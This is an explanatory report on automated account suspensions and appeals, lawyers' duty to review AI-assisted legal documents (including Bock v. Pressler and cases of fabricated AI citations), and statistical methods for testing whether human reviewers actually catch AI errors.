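*Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays several users' stories from the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs an events group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She said her posts were family friendly. Hackers had taken over the accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

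Another user, Jasmine Ault, said she lost 20 years of photographs and contacts when Meta disabled her accounts. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*, she appealed and within minutes got a message saying the case was closed and she couldn't appeal again. She said Meta never told her which rule she had broken, and that she couldn't reach a person even after paying for faster support.

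A person may have looked at the appeal even though it was refused quickly, since a reviewer can recognise some violations in seconds. But nobody could have weighed Ault's explanation, because she didn't know what she was supposed to explain.

An Irish Times columnist wrote in 2025 that an automated system had locked her out of Gmail for sending spam, which she denies. She appealed several times, and Google refused each time without giving reasons. After she asked Google's press office for comment, she got her account back by the end of the day.

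These stories come from the users themselves, and newspapers choose the most sympathetic cases, so they can't show how common wrongful bans are. They suggest that some users got a proper second review only because a journalist asked for one. Even the Oversight Board's case, where the decision went against the account holder, depended on someone contacting Meta's staff directly.

Meta said in March 2026 that it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals, and later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review. A Meta spokesman replied that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts a newspaper asked about, so those cases aren't evidence against the new tools.

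The 13% is hard to interpret without knowing what Meta counted as a mistake and how it found them. Even with fewer mistakes per decision, the total can rise if the tools make more decisions than staff did. If staff made 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, the tools would make 87 in the same number of decisions, but about 104 in 12,000.

Meta also launched an AI support assistant in 2026. McConnell says it helps with forgotten passwords and makes it easier for users to see why Meta removed their content, how to appeal and what happens next. If it works, it will address some of the Board's complaints about notice, but a user who understands why Meta banned her still needs someone who can lift the ban. Automated support also has risks. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. Any person or system that can restore an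 account has to verify that the request comes from its owner.

### What reversal rates measure

Platforms often cite their appeal results as evidence of accuracy, but the reversal rate depends on who appeals and how carefully the company reviews the appeals, as well as on how many suspensions were wrong. If users win only 6% of appeals, that doesn't show that 94% of suspensions were right.

Suppose the marketplace suspends all 1,000 flagged sellers, 100 of them wrongly, and compare two appeal systems using invented numbers:

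| | Specific notice, careful review | Vague notice, hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sellers who appeal (of 100) | 60 | 10 |
| Fraudsters who appeal (of 900) | 40 | 40 |
| Honest sellers reinstated | 45 | 2 |
| Fraudsters reinstated | 5 | 1 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 6% |
| Honest sellers still suspended | 55 | 98 |

In both systems, 10% of the suspensions were wrong. The company with the worse appeals process had the lower reversal rate because most of the wrongly suspended sellers gave up and reviewers rejected nearly all the appeals from the rest. A manager who set a target for fewer reversals would reward the worse process.

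Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 show how little a reversal rate reveals about the number of wrongful bans. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, about 0.37% of the total. If those reversals were correct, at least 0.37% of all bans were wrong. If all bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been wrongful. Both figures fit the published numbers. The true number is probably much nearer the lower figure, because guilty users have less reason to appeal, but that's a guess about users who never appealed.

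Comparing platforms is even harder. McConnell says Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Many of those must be fake accounts that software creates in bulk, and their operators may not bother to appeal. If Meta blocked another billion fake accounts, wrongful bans would make up a smaller share of the total, but no user would be better off.

Random spot checks would give a better estimate of the error rate. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues say platforms should ideally publish both their AI's errors and their reversal rates.

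### What an appeal needs that a first review doesn't

When a seller appeals a suspension, the employee who suspended her has already written down his reasons. If he also handles the appeal, confirmation bias may lead him to look for evidence that he was right, so someone else should decide it, ideally before reading his reasons.

Reviewers can also disagree about the same evidence. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes a video of a Pakistani politician calling for public officials, including himself, to be hanged. Meta's systems flagged it 45 times as a possible incitement to violence. One human reviewer thought it broke the rules and another thought it didn't. Specialists then decided that it didn't, and the Oversight Board later agreed. If Meta had asked only one of the two reviewers, the result would have depended on which one. A platform can't send every appeal to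 specialists, but it can send those on which two reviewers disagree.

The seller must be able to add evidence, so she needs to know what she is accused of. If the notice mentions only "suspicious activity", she can only reply that she did nothing wrong, as a fraudster would too, and the reviewer learns almost nothing from her reply. If nine in ten flags are correct, and honest sellers and fraudsters are equally likely to appeal, the chance that she is honest stays at about 10%. But if the notice says that someone changed her bank account 25 minutes after a login from a new device, she can send her rental contract in Spain and a letter from the new bank. If an honest seller is 30 times as likely as a fraudster to produce these documents, the chance rises to 77%. The reviewer can then phone her to settle the remaining doubt.

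After a successful appeal, the company should also restore the seller's balance, listings and customer ratings as well as her login, as far as possible. It should delete the strike so that it doesn't count against her next time. The company also has to stop the software from repeating the mistake. In one of the cases in Constantin's article, Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again a few days later for copyright, and then restored it once more. The company should keep the account's data at least until the time for appealing has passed, because it can't restore what it has deleted.

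Skeadas and colleagues suggest weighing the risk to everyone involved and using temporary restrictions while a permanent ban is under review. The marketplace could let the seller keep trading but hold her payouts, which would protect her customers' orders and most of the disputed money. This wouldn't be safe if she were suspected of never shipping her goods.

### Fraudsters and volume

One serious objection from companies is that explaining suspensions helps people who want to cheat. A fraudster who runs 50 accounts can compare the notices, work out that the model reacts to a new bank account added within an hour of a foreign login, and wait two hours next time. The columnist locked out of Gmail came to have some sympathy for Google on this point.

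A vague notice hurts honest users more than dishonest ones, because a fraudster already knows what he did but an honest seller doesn't know what to disprove. The Court of Appeal's ruling on Uber and Ola suggests a reasonable compromise, since it rejected total secrecy without requiring the companies to publish everything. A marketplace can tell the seller which rule is at issue and which events on her account look suspicious, while withholding the thresholds and exact weights. Some fraudsters will still learn from this. If a method of fraud is particularly easy to adapt, an employee could phone the seller and ask an open question, such as why she changed banks, before giving her the details. An outside dispute body could also see material that the seller can't.

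The harder objection is the volume of appeals. If a platform suspended a billion accounts a year and 3.5% of the owners appealed, as with Anthropic's bans, it would receive 35 million appeals. It would need almost 9,000 reviewers if each appeal took 20 minutes and each reviewer did six hours of careful work a day, 220 days a year. Clearer notices would bring in more appeals, and a fraudster can use a script to file thousands in the time a reviewer takes to read one.

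Skeadas and colleagues, who have worked on these problems in practice, would ideally require human review before a permanent ban only for established accounts that a person runs, and they accept bulk action against scripted accounts. If one in 20 of those 35 million appeals came from established accounts, about 440 reviewers could handle them. A company that can't afford human review for these accounts has a weak case for closing them permanently, since it could restrict them until a reviewer is available.

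Software would presumably decide which accounts count as established, so its mistakes would affect who gets a human reviewer. A hacker who takes over a ten-year-old account would be treated as an established user, while someone who joined last week to open a shop looks much like a bot. The platform could let newcomers prove themselves through a phone call or an identity check, but some honest people will be unwilling to send their passport to a company that has just accused them of fraud.

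## Legal work: who stands behind an AI-assisted document

A suspended seller rarely learns who reviewed her account, or whether anyone did. But if the marketplace sues her, its lawyer signs the claim by name. To her and the court, the signature means that the lawyer has read the document and has grounds for what it says. A lawyer who signs without checking misleads them both, even if every sentence in the document is true.

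Senders of other legal documents certify less. A company's reply to a customer's legal complaint usually contains no formal certificate, although the customer's lawyer may later quote the reply in court. Under American copyright law, the sender of a takedown notice doesn't have to be a lawyer, but must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the owner.

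The main danger in answering a police request for a user's data is that the company can't take the data back. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given user data to hackers who posed as police officers. Software can gather the records, but a person should read the request before the company releases them.

### Four seconds on a lawsuit

American courts worked out what a lawyer's signature implies, mostly in debt collection cases, long before lawyers had language models. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors to mislead people, for instance by falsely implying that a letter comes from an attorney.

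In Clomon v. Jackson (1993), a collection agency sent about a million letters a year under the letterhead and printed signature of an attorney, whom insideARM, a trade publication for debt collectors, describes as the agency's part-time general counsel. He had approved the form letter and the procedure for sending it, but he never looked at a debtor's file. The appeals court found the letters misleading because an attorney's signature implies that the attorney has formed an opinion about that debtor's case.

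In Nielsen v. Dickerson (2002), the attorney lost even though he had looked at nearly every debtor's data, for a few seconds each, before his letters went out. The court called his review "ministerial" because he had only checked the creditor's data for gaps and errors and had not judged for himself whether anyone owed the money.

*Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (McNulty, 2014), a federal court opinion from New Jersey, extended this reasoning from letters to lawsuits. The law firm Pressler had sued Bock on behalf of a company that had bought his credit card debt of about $8,000. The company sent Pressler its data electronically. Computers and non-lawyers checked the data several times for problems such as a death, a bankruptcy or an expired time limit. Staff then used it to fill in a standard complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. One attorney, Ralph Gulko, approved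 all the firm's collection complaints for New Jersey. He had the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data on another, and he typed "GD", for "good", to sign it.

Gulko reviewed 300 to 400 complaints on an average day and sometimes as many as 1,000. On the day he approved the complaint against Bock, he reviewed 673 and rejected 10. Computer records showed that he had Bock's file open for four seconds. Nobody at the firm had seen Bock's credit card agreement or the contract that transferred his debt, although the complaint began with the claim that Pressler's client now owned the account. The same sentence called the bank a defendant, a mistake that a careful reader would probably have noticed.

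McNulty had no objection to the automation. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the attorney, by the time of signing, has

1. drafted it or carefully reviewed it, and
2. made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient for a good-faith belief that the facts support the claims and the law warrants them.

McNulty based this test on the court rules that define what a signature certifies. Gulko had met neither requirement. Pressler argued that nothing in the complaint was false, but McNulty reasoned that it falsely implied an attorney had been meaningfully involved.

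### What the doctrine counts as review

If Gulko had spent two minutes comparing the two screens, he might have met the first requirement, but that wouldn't have been enough. Both screens showed data from the same client, so comparing them could reveal a copying error but not that the client had never bought the debt.

Another federal judge had set a more specific test in Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz (2009). In her view, the attorney had to review at least the credit card agreement and the client's own collection file, and couldn't rely on paralegals or another law firm to do it. McNulty deliberately left his test more general. He wrote that the four-second review might have mattered less if Gulko had learned the relevant contents of the agreement and the transfer in some other way.

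That could allow a lawyer to check shared documents once for all the complaints that rely on them. If 400 of a day's complaints came from one purchase of debts, reading the standard agreement and the transfer contract for half an hour would add only 4.5 seconds per complaint. Someone would still have to confirm that Bock's account was on the list of transferred debts, and a judge who followed Miller would also want the attorney to open Bock's file.

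A heavy caseload doesn't prove a lack of review. McNulty mentions a Maryland case against an attorney who was counsel of record in more than 11,000 other collection cases. The judge dismissed the claim against the attorney because the plaintiff had said too little about how the attorney worked.

A disclaimer doesn't necessarily protect the lawyer either. In Lesher v. Law Offices of Mitchell N. Kay (2011), a law firm's letter said on the back that no attorney had reviewed the account. The appeals court still found the letter misleading, because the front suggested that the debtor might face legal action.

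Lawyers have complained that all this shows them what to avoid but not what to do. According to insideARM, no court or regulator has set out a procedure that an attorney can follow and be sure of complying. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed one in 2019 that would have protected attorneys who drafted or reviewed the document, personally reviewed the supporting information and concluded that the claims had a basis in fact and law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB's final collections rule* (2020) reports that the industry expected the proposal to lead to more litigation, while consumer advocates thought it too lenient. The Bureau dropped it but insisted that the doctrine itself was valid.

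Some lawyers think the doctrine shouldn't exist. Narita, in *Why the Meaningful Involvement Doctrine Should Not Exist Under the FDCPA*, argues that the statute only forbids false claims that a communication comes from an attorney, and that some appeals courts have stretched this into a duty to review files. The text contains no such duty, but if an attorney's permission to use a signature were enough, the agency in Clomon could have sent its million letters a year "from an attorney" who knew nothing about any of the debtors.

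### What happened to Bock's judgment

Bock won $1,000, the most the statute allows without proof of loss. When Pressler appealed, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission supported Bock. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC file joint amicus brief in FDCPA case* (2015) quotes their view that four seconds of review is not enough "under any conceivable standard".

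The appeal court never ruled on that. In 2016 the Supreme Court held, in Spokeo v. Robins, that a person can't sue in federal court over a company's breach of a statute unless the person has suffered a concrete harm. The appeal court set Bock's judgment aside and asked McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered one. Pressler said that poor review could have harmed only its own client, which may have received less legal work than it paid for.

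McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, rejected this argument and restored the judgment. People who wrongly believe that a lawyer has found the claim sound may pay for a lawyer of their own, or accept a bad settlement because they can't afford one. But McNulty also said that a debtor is entitled only to the truth about whether an attorney's review took place, not to the review itself.

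Similar lawsuits have probably become harder to win. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled out damages for a risk of harm that never materialised, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. In 2025 the federal appeal court in Chicago reversed a $250 award over a debt collector's delay in reporting a dispute, because the plaintiff hadn't proved any injury, according to Orrick's *Seventh Circuit reverses lower court's FDCPA case, holding plaintiff lacked standing* (2025). But the same year, the appeal court for the western states let a consumer sue over a single unwanted letter, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reports. None of these three cases concerned attorney review, so they don't change McNulty's reading of a signature. A plaintiff in Bock's position would now be wise to show that the signature led her to pay or lose something.

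### Citations to cases that don't exist

Pressler's system copied its data from a real client, but a language model can also invent the law. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in France, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly false citations. It listed roughly 500 decisions by October 2025 and has kept growing. It includes only false material that a court noticed and wrote about, so it misses anything that went unnoticed or that an opponent quietly got corrected. Many entries concern people without a lawyer. The database also doesn't give the total number of filings, so it can't show how often AI-assisted documents contain invented material.

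The leading English judgment, Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey (June 2025), dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister for a homeless man had cited five judgments that didn't exist. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, the claimant's side had cited 45 cases, of which 18 didn't exist and many others didn't contain the quoted words or support the argument. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it.

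The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It said that guidance alone wasn't enough, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps to make sure lawyers complied. It referred both lawyers to their regulators. The solicitor's mistake resembles Gulko's, since each accepted the client's material without checking it and put a professional name to it.

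The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and the amount of checking required under it depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misleading arguments and omitted binding precedents.

Courts have disagreed about whether they need special rules for AI-assisted filings. In 2023, the federal appeals court in New Orleans proposed that lawyers certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but it dropped the idea in 2024. A lawyer's ordinary signature already covers the accuracy of a filing, so an extra certificate might do little more than remind lawyers of that responsibility.

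Penalties have become harsher. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in Mata v. Avianca, the first of these cases to become widely known. In Johnson v. Dunn (2025), a federal judge in Alabama considered fines inadequate, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case. One had used ChatGPT to add the false citations, and the other two hadn't checked his work. As in Miller, they could not rely on a colleague's involvement in place of their own.

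### How often legal research tools are wrong

Some commercial legal research tools search a database of real judgments before answering, which should prevent many fabrications. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with more than 200 questions and found that the tools hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of their answers. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a real source that didn't support it, so a reviewer who only checked that the cited cases existed would have missed many of these errors.

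At those rates, if errors were independent, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have had a 2% to 16% chance of getting ten answers free of hallucinations. Many of the test questions were deliberately difficult, so the products might have done better on routine work. They have also changed a great deal since.

A newer test of different tools was more favorable. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published results for three legal research products and ChatGPT on about 200 questions. All four scored between 74% and 78%, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers working without AI. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part. The scores also cover qualities such as the choice of sources, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate. Given the lawyers' score, documents written without AI need checking too.

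### Three checks on one paragraph

A reviewer can check separately whether a source exists, whether it says what the document claims, and whether the argument or decision is sound. To see who can do each, suppose the suspended seller's lawyer writes to the marketplace. It froze her payout for 19 days, she paid her rent late, and she wants €900 in compensation. An AI system drafts this paragraph of the reply, in which the clause and the court case are invented for the example:

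> Clause 14 of our seller terms allows us to hold a payout for up to 30 days if we suspect fraud. We held your client's payout for 19 days. In Harlow v. Tradepost (2021), the court confirmed that a marketplace is not liable for losses during such a hold. Your client therefore has no claim.

A support agent can check whether the sources exist. He looks for clause 14 in the terms that applied on the day of the freeze, the hold in the payment records, and the Harlow case in a public database of judgments. He should search for each himself instead of following links in the draft. If he can't find the case, he tells the lawyer, because it may still be real: free databases leave out some judgments.

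The agent can also do part of the second check. He can confirm the 19 days from the payment records. But clause 14 allows 30 days only if the marketplace gives the seller a reason within 48 hours, and otherwise the limit is ten. He finds that the seller received an email on the first day that mentioned "suspicious activity". Whether that counts as a reason is a legal question, so he passes it on. A lawyer has to read Harlow, because its meaning depends on the facts and on which parts of the judgment were necessary to the result. The case is real, but the lawyer finds that it doesn't support the paragraph, because the seller in that case had entered the wrong bank details himself.

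Only a lawyer should do the third check. Even if the draft had described the clause and the case correctly, "no claim" might not follow. A court might refuse to enforce the clause, and the seller might have a separate claim under data protection law if nobody reviewed the freeze. The lawyer also has to consider whether the reply admits anything that could hurt the company later. She may advise that paying €900 would cost less than arguing, but someone with the authority to spend the money has to decide whether to pay.

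The agent has found the problem with the 48 hours and saved the lawyer some searching, but the agent can't approve the paragraph. If the marketplace sends it under the lawyer's name after only the agent's checks, it will have recreated Pressler's arrangement on a smaller scale.

The same checks work for the other documents. Before a company sends a takedown notice, software can confirm that a video is online and contains the company's song, but deciding whether the video is a lawful parody requires legal judgement. When police request user data, an employee can confirm that the request is genuine by calling the police on a number from their official website, and can compare the exported data with the request line by line. A lawyer should decide whether the law requires the company to comply, at least when the request is unusual or covers private messages.

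### Whether checking uses up the time saved

A lawyer who verifies everything in an AI draft can still finish sooner than if she wrote the document herself. Suppose a reply with six sources takes her 90 minutes by hand, with 30 minutes each to find the sources, read them and write. With AI, she spends five minutes on the draft, an agent spends six confirming that the sources exist, and she spends 30 reading them and 20 reconsidering and rewriting the argument. That is 61 minutes in total, 55 of them hers. Reading the sources adds no time, because she would have to read them either way. Skipping the reading would save another half hour, which helps explain how false citations reach the courts.

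*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students completed six legal tasks. Some used Vincent AI, which searches legal sources, some used OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model, and others worked without AI. Productivity, measured as the quality of the work per minute, rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The gains were especially large for drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints. Students who used o1-preview handed in more invented material than students without AI, while those who used Vincent handed in about the same amount.

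These gains account for whatever checking the students chose to do. The students had no clients and signed nothing, so they may have checked less than a practising lawyer should. If so, the real saving would be smaller. Both tools are also two years old, and newer ones may draft better or need less correction.

The objection is much stronger for routine documents. Pressler's complaints required no research and hardly any writing, so a proper review would have taken most of the lawyer's time on each. At 12 minutes each, the 673 complaints would have taken an attorney about 135 hours to review. Pressler called its standardised method the "secret sauce" that let it compete. A firm that reviewed every file would have had to charge more or file fewer lawsuits, and some creditors would then have given up on small debts, including ones that people really owed.

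Under Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. That is reasonable when she wants an overview for her own use. It's a poor model for debt lawsuits, because each defendant receives a document with a lawyer's name on it, and the lawyer can't tell from a successful test on other people's files whether this defendant owes the money.

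## How to tell whether review is catching errors

A company can test its reviewers by measuring what share of the AI's wrong outputs they catch and what share of its correct outputs they change to wrong ones. Knowing that they check the outputs isn't enough. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and only 2% reported no oversight at all, but those figures don't show how many errors the checking caught.

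### Override rate

The override rate is the share of the machine's outputs that reviewers change. The EDPS lists it among possible performance indicators, and software can calculate it without anyone reopening a file. But two companies can have the same override rate and very different results:

| | Marketplace A | Marketplace B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags per 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong flags reversed | 20 | 19 |
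| Right flags reversed | 9 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Share of wrong flags caught | 20% | 95% |
| Honest sellers still suspended | 80 | 1 |

The rate depends on three things at once:

override rate = e × H + (1 − e) × F,

where e is the share of flags that are wrong, and H and F are the shares of wrong and right flags that reviewers reverse. A company that knows only the override rate can't work out any of the three. DLA Piper makes the same point in words: almost no overrides may mean an excellent system or excessive reliance on it, while many overrides may come from a badly calibrated system, poor training or a confusing screen.

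The override rate is even less useful as a target. A reviewer who has to override 5% of Marketplace A's flags could meet the target by clearing 50 sellers at random, on average five honest ones and 45 fraudsters. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating. If overrides fall from 29 per 1,000 to five per 1,000 in the week that the queue doubles, reviewers may have stopped reading the cases.

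### Time, agreement and appeals

A very short review time is good evidence of a poor review, as with the four seconds spent on Bock's file. A long review time is weaker evidence of a good review, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages also conceal variation between files. An average of 3.6 minutes could mean that every file gets 3.6 minutes, or that out of 1,000 files, 236 get 12 minutes and 764 get one.

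If two reviewers decide the same cases separately, the company can see how much a seller's fate depends on who gets her file. The raw percentage of agreement flatters reviewers who nearly always confirm. Two people who each cleared 29 of 1,000 accounts at random would agree on about 94% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

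If the two reviewers agreed on 96% of cases, kappa would be about 0.29, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Each would have reversed 29 decisions, but only nine of those would be the same. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that they were right, since both may have read the same incomplete summary.

Appeals bring in evidence from the person affected, which the other measures lack. DLA Piper advises companies to treat repeated successful appeals as a reason to fix the process as well as the individual cases. The reversal rate can't be used to measure accuracy because it depends too much on who appeals.

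### Blind re-review

A company can estimate what share of the model's errors reviewers catch by having someone else decide a random sample of ordinary cases without seeing the model's recommendation or the first decision.

Suppose a second reviewer at Marketplace A re-reviews all 29 reversals and 200 of the 971 confirmed suspensions. The second reviewer agrees with 20 of the reversals and finds that 16 of the 200 suspensions, or 8%, were wrong. That implies about 78 wrong suspensions among the 971, so the first reviewer caught 20 of roughly 98 wrong flags, or 20%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 14% and 29%. At 12 minutes a case, the second review takes about 46 hours.

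This assumes that the second reviewer is always right. If he recognises only 80% of the wrong suspensions and mistakenly clears 5% of the fraudsters, he will report about 22 errors among the 200, but about nine of those suspensions will have been correct. The company therefore needs better evidence to settle the disagreements. It could phone the seller or wait a few weeks to see whether buyers complain about past orders. It should report any cases it can't settle as unresolved.

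### Seeded errors

With a seeded error, the company knows the right answer in advance. For example, it could take the file of a seller it wrongly suspended and later cleared with proof, change the names and dates, and put the file back in the queue with the model's original recommendation. The EDPS recommends such tests where they don't affect real people or harm the reviewers' performance. The software therefore has to prevent decisions on seeded cases from being applied to anyone's account.

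Suppose reviewers catch 10 of 50 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33% (using the Wilson formula, a common method for proportions). The company can reject a claim that reviewers catch half of all errors, but it can't tell whether they catch one in eight or three in ten. Using four times as many seeded errors only roughly halves the interval's width. If reviewers catch 40 of 200, the interval is about 15% to 26%.

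Measuring an improvement takes more seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 20% to 40% after a training course, the company needs about 80 seeds before the course and 80 after it. For a rise from 20% to 30%, it needs about 290 each time. Judging individuals is harder still. If ten reviewers share 50 seeds, each gets five, and a reviewer who catches one of the five could have a true catch rate anywhere from 4% to 62%.

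These calculations assume that the cases are independent, so 50 versions of the same move to Spain would provide much less evidence than 50 different errors. The company also has to check how reviewers treat correct flags, because someone who clears every seller will catch all 50 planted errors.

Reviewers may learn to spot planted cases. The seller in a planted case might have no recent orders, the files might always arrive on the first Monday of the month, or reviewers might tell each other what to look for. The company can use recent cases, add two a day for five weeks instead of 50 at once, and use each case only once. Afterwards, it can ask reviewers to guess which cases were planted. If they guess better than chance, the measured catch rate is probably too high.

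Seeding can also make reviewers more alert than usual. If only 10 of 1,000 flags are wrong, adding 50 seeds in one day raises the share of wrong flags from 1% to almost 6%, and reviewers who keep finding errors have good reason to look harder. The EDPS lists seeding as a way to keep reviewers vigilant, but the company can't assume they catch as many errors on days without seeds.

Planted cases can test only for errors the company already knows about. If it has never noticed that its model misjudges sellers from one small country, it won't plant such a case, but a blind re-review might find one.

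### Comparing reviewed and unreviewed decisions

To find out whether review helps overall, the company can compare its reviewers' decisions with the model's recommendations, which show what the model would have done alone. Marketplace A's model would have suspended all 1,000 sellers and made 100 errors, compared with 89 after review. Counting these errors requires knowing which sellers were honest, which a blind re-review can estimate.

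Comparing different groups of cases is riskier because the groups may have differed from the start, as in the Michigan figures. Random assignment solves this problem. Leaving half of all suspensions unreviewed for an experiment would be hard to justify, but a shop could review a random half of its small refund refusals, which normally get no review, and compare complaints and corrections between the two halves.

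The company may also want to know whether the model helps its reviewers. To find out, it has to hide the model's recommendation from some reviewers while the software records the recommendation they would have seen.

### How the effect changes with experience

A tool may affect reviewers differently in their first week than after a year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) looked at 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

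They define four effects of a tool at a given time. Suppose four groups of reviewers decide similar cases after six months, with these invented results:

| Access to the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 86% |
| Had it throughout | 83% |
| Had it until now, but not for this case | 76% |

The immediate effect is the 6-point gain on first use. The habituation effect is the change from repeated use, here a loss of 3 points. The two add up to the global effect, a gain of 3 points over never having had the tool. The skilling effect is the difference between reviewers who have just lost the tool and those who never had it. Here it is a loss of 4 points, which suggests that using the tool has made the reviewers who lost it worse at working alone.

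A trial that measured only the global effect would not show that the tool had been twice as helpful at first. When a benefit fades like this, Wang and Baiocchi suggest further training, or giving advice only where it helps most. If a tool does harm at first and helps later, reviewers should practise with it before they decide real cases. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews, because the same decline could come from reviewers following all of the tool's advice or starting to ignore it.

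To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. It assigns reviewers at random to have the tool always, never, from one of several start dates or until one of several end dates. Researchers often randomise individual cases instead, so that the same reviewer sees advice in some and not in others. This gives a biased result if habits carry over between cases. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, the long-run error in the estimated effect is

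bias = −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β,

where p is the share of cases with advice, μ is how often the advice is right, and β is how much constant use raises the chance that a reviewer follows it. If p is 50%, μ is 90% and β is 20 percentage points, the trial understates the tool's effect on accuracy by 8 points. A reviewer who sees advice in only half of the cases develops only half of the habit.

In this model, overall accuracy rises as reviewers defer more to the advice, because the advice is usually right. But reviewers also catch fewer of the wrong outputs, so a company should measure its catch rate separately from overall accuracy.

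The double wedge needs many reviewers. In simulations with a β of 20 points, it needed about 175 decision-makers to give a more accurate estimate than randomising cases. With a β of 5 points, it needed almost 3,700. Wang and Baiocchi's results come from theory and simulation, and assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. A marketplace with ten reviewers would do better to repeat its seeded tests every few months and start a new series whenever it changes the model.

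### Which records to keep

A company can't run most of these tests if it logs only overrides. Marketplace A's 80 missed errors, for example, are all among the suspensions its reviewers confirmed, so a log of overrides would omit them. For every case, the company needs to record the model's version, score and recommendation, the records the reviewer opened, the time the review took, and the reviewer's decision and reasons. It should later add any evidence of whether the decision was right, such as a successful appeal or a payment dispute. It also needs to keep a list of the seeded cases where reviewers can't see it.

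The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, says organisations should log overrides with the reasons for them and record what reviewers considered in reaching their decisions. Organisations should also have a written test plan that sets out the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for error, and report the results to senior management. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", where organisations give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

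The EDPS asks EU institutions to record and analyse all overrides, document how often reviewers agree, and measure their accuracy and speed in each seeded test. It also asks them to reconsider how they oversee a system whenever they update it. The EDPS checklist is for self-assessment and isn't a formal test of compliance. Neither regulator sets a minimum catch rate.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

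Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm when nobody has shown that the oversight works. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. His argument runs roughly as follows:

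1. Governments defend their use of error-prone or controversial algorithms by saying that a person oversees the decisions.
2. This defence works only if people can tell the algorithm's bad outputs from its good ones.
3. Most research finds that they can't do so reliably, even with discretion, explanations or training.
4. Oversight therefore leaves much of the harm in place.
5. It nevertheless reassures the public and gives officials and vendors someone else to blame.
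6. Policies that rely on it therefore legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them.

To support the third premise, Green cites American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. For the fifth, he describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he put the system's error rate at 96%.

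Green also sees a contradiction in what policymakers ask of overseers. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then relies on the same staff to correct its predictions. In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, but upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

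The third premise is the most disputed. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its mistakes. Unreliable reviewers can still be useful, too. Marketplace A's reviewer catches only a fifth of the wrong flags but reduces the total number of errors.

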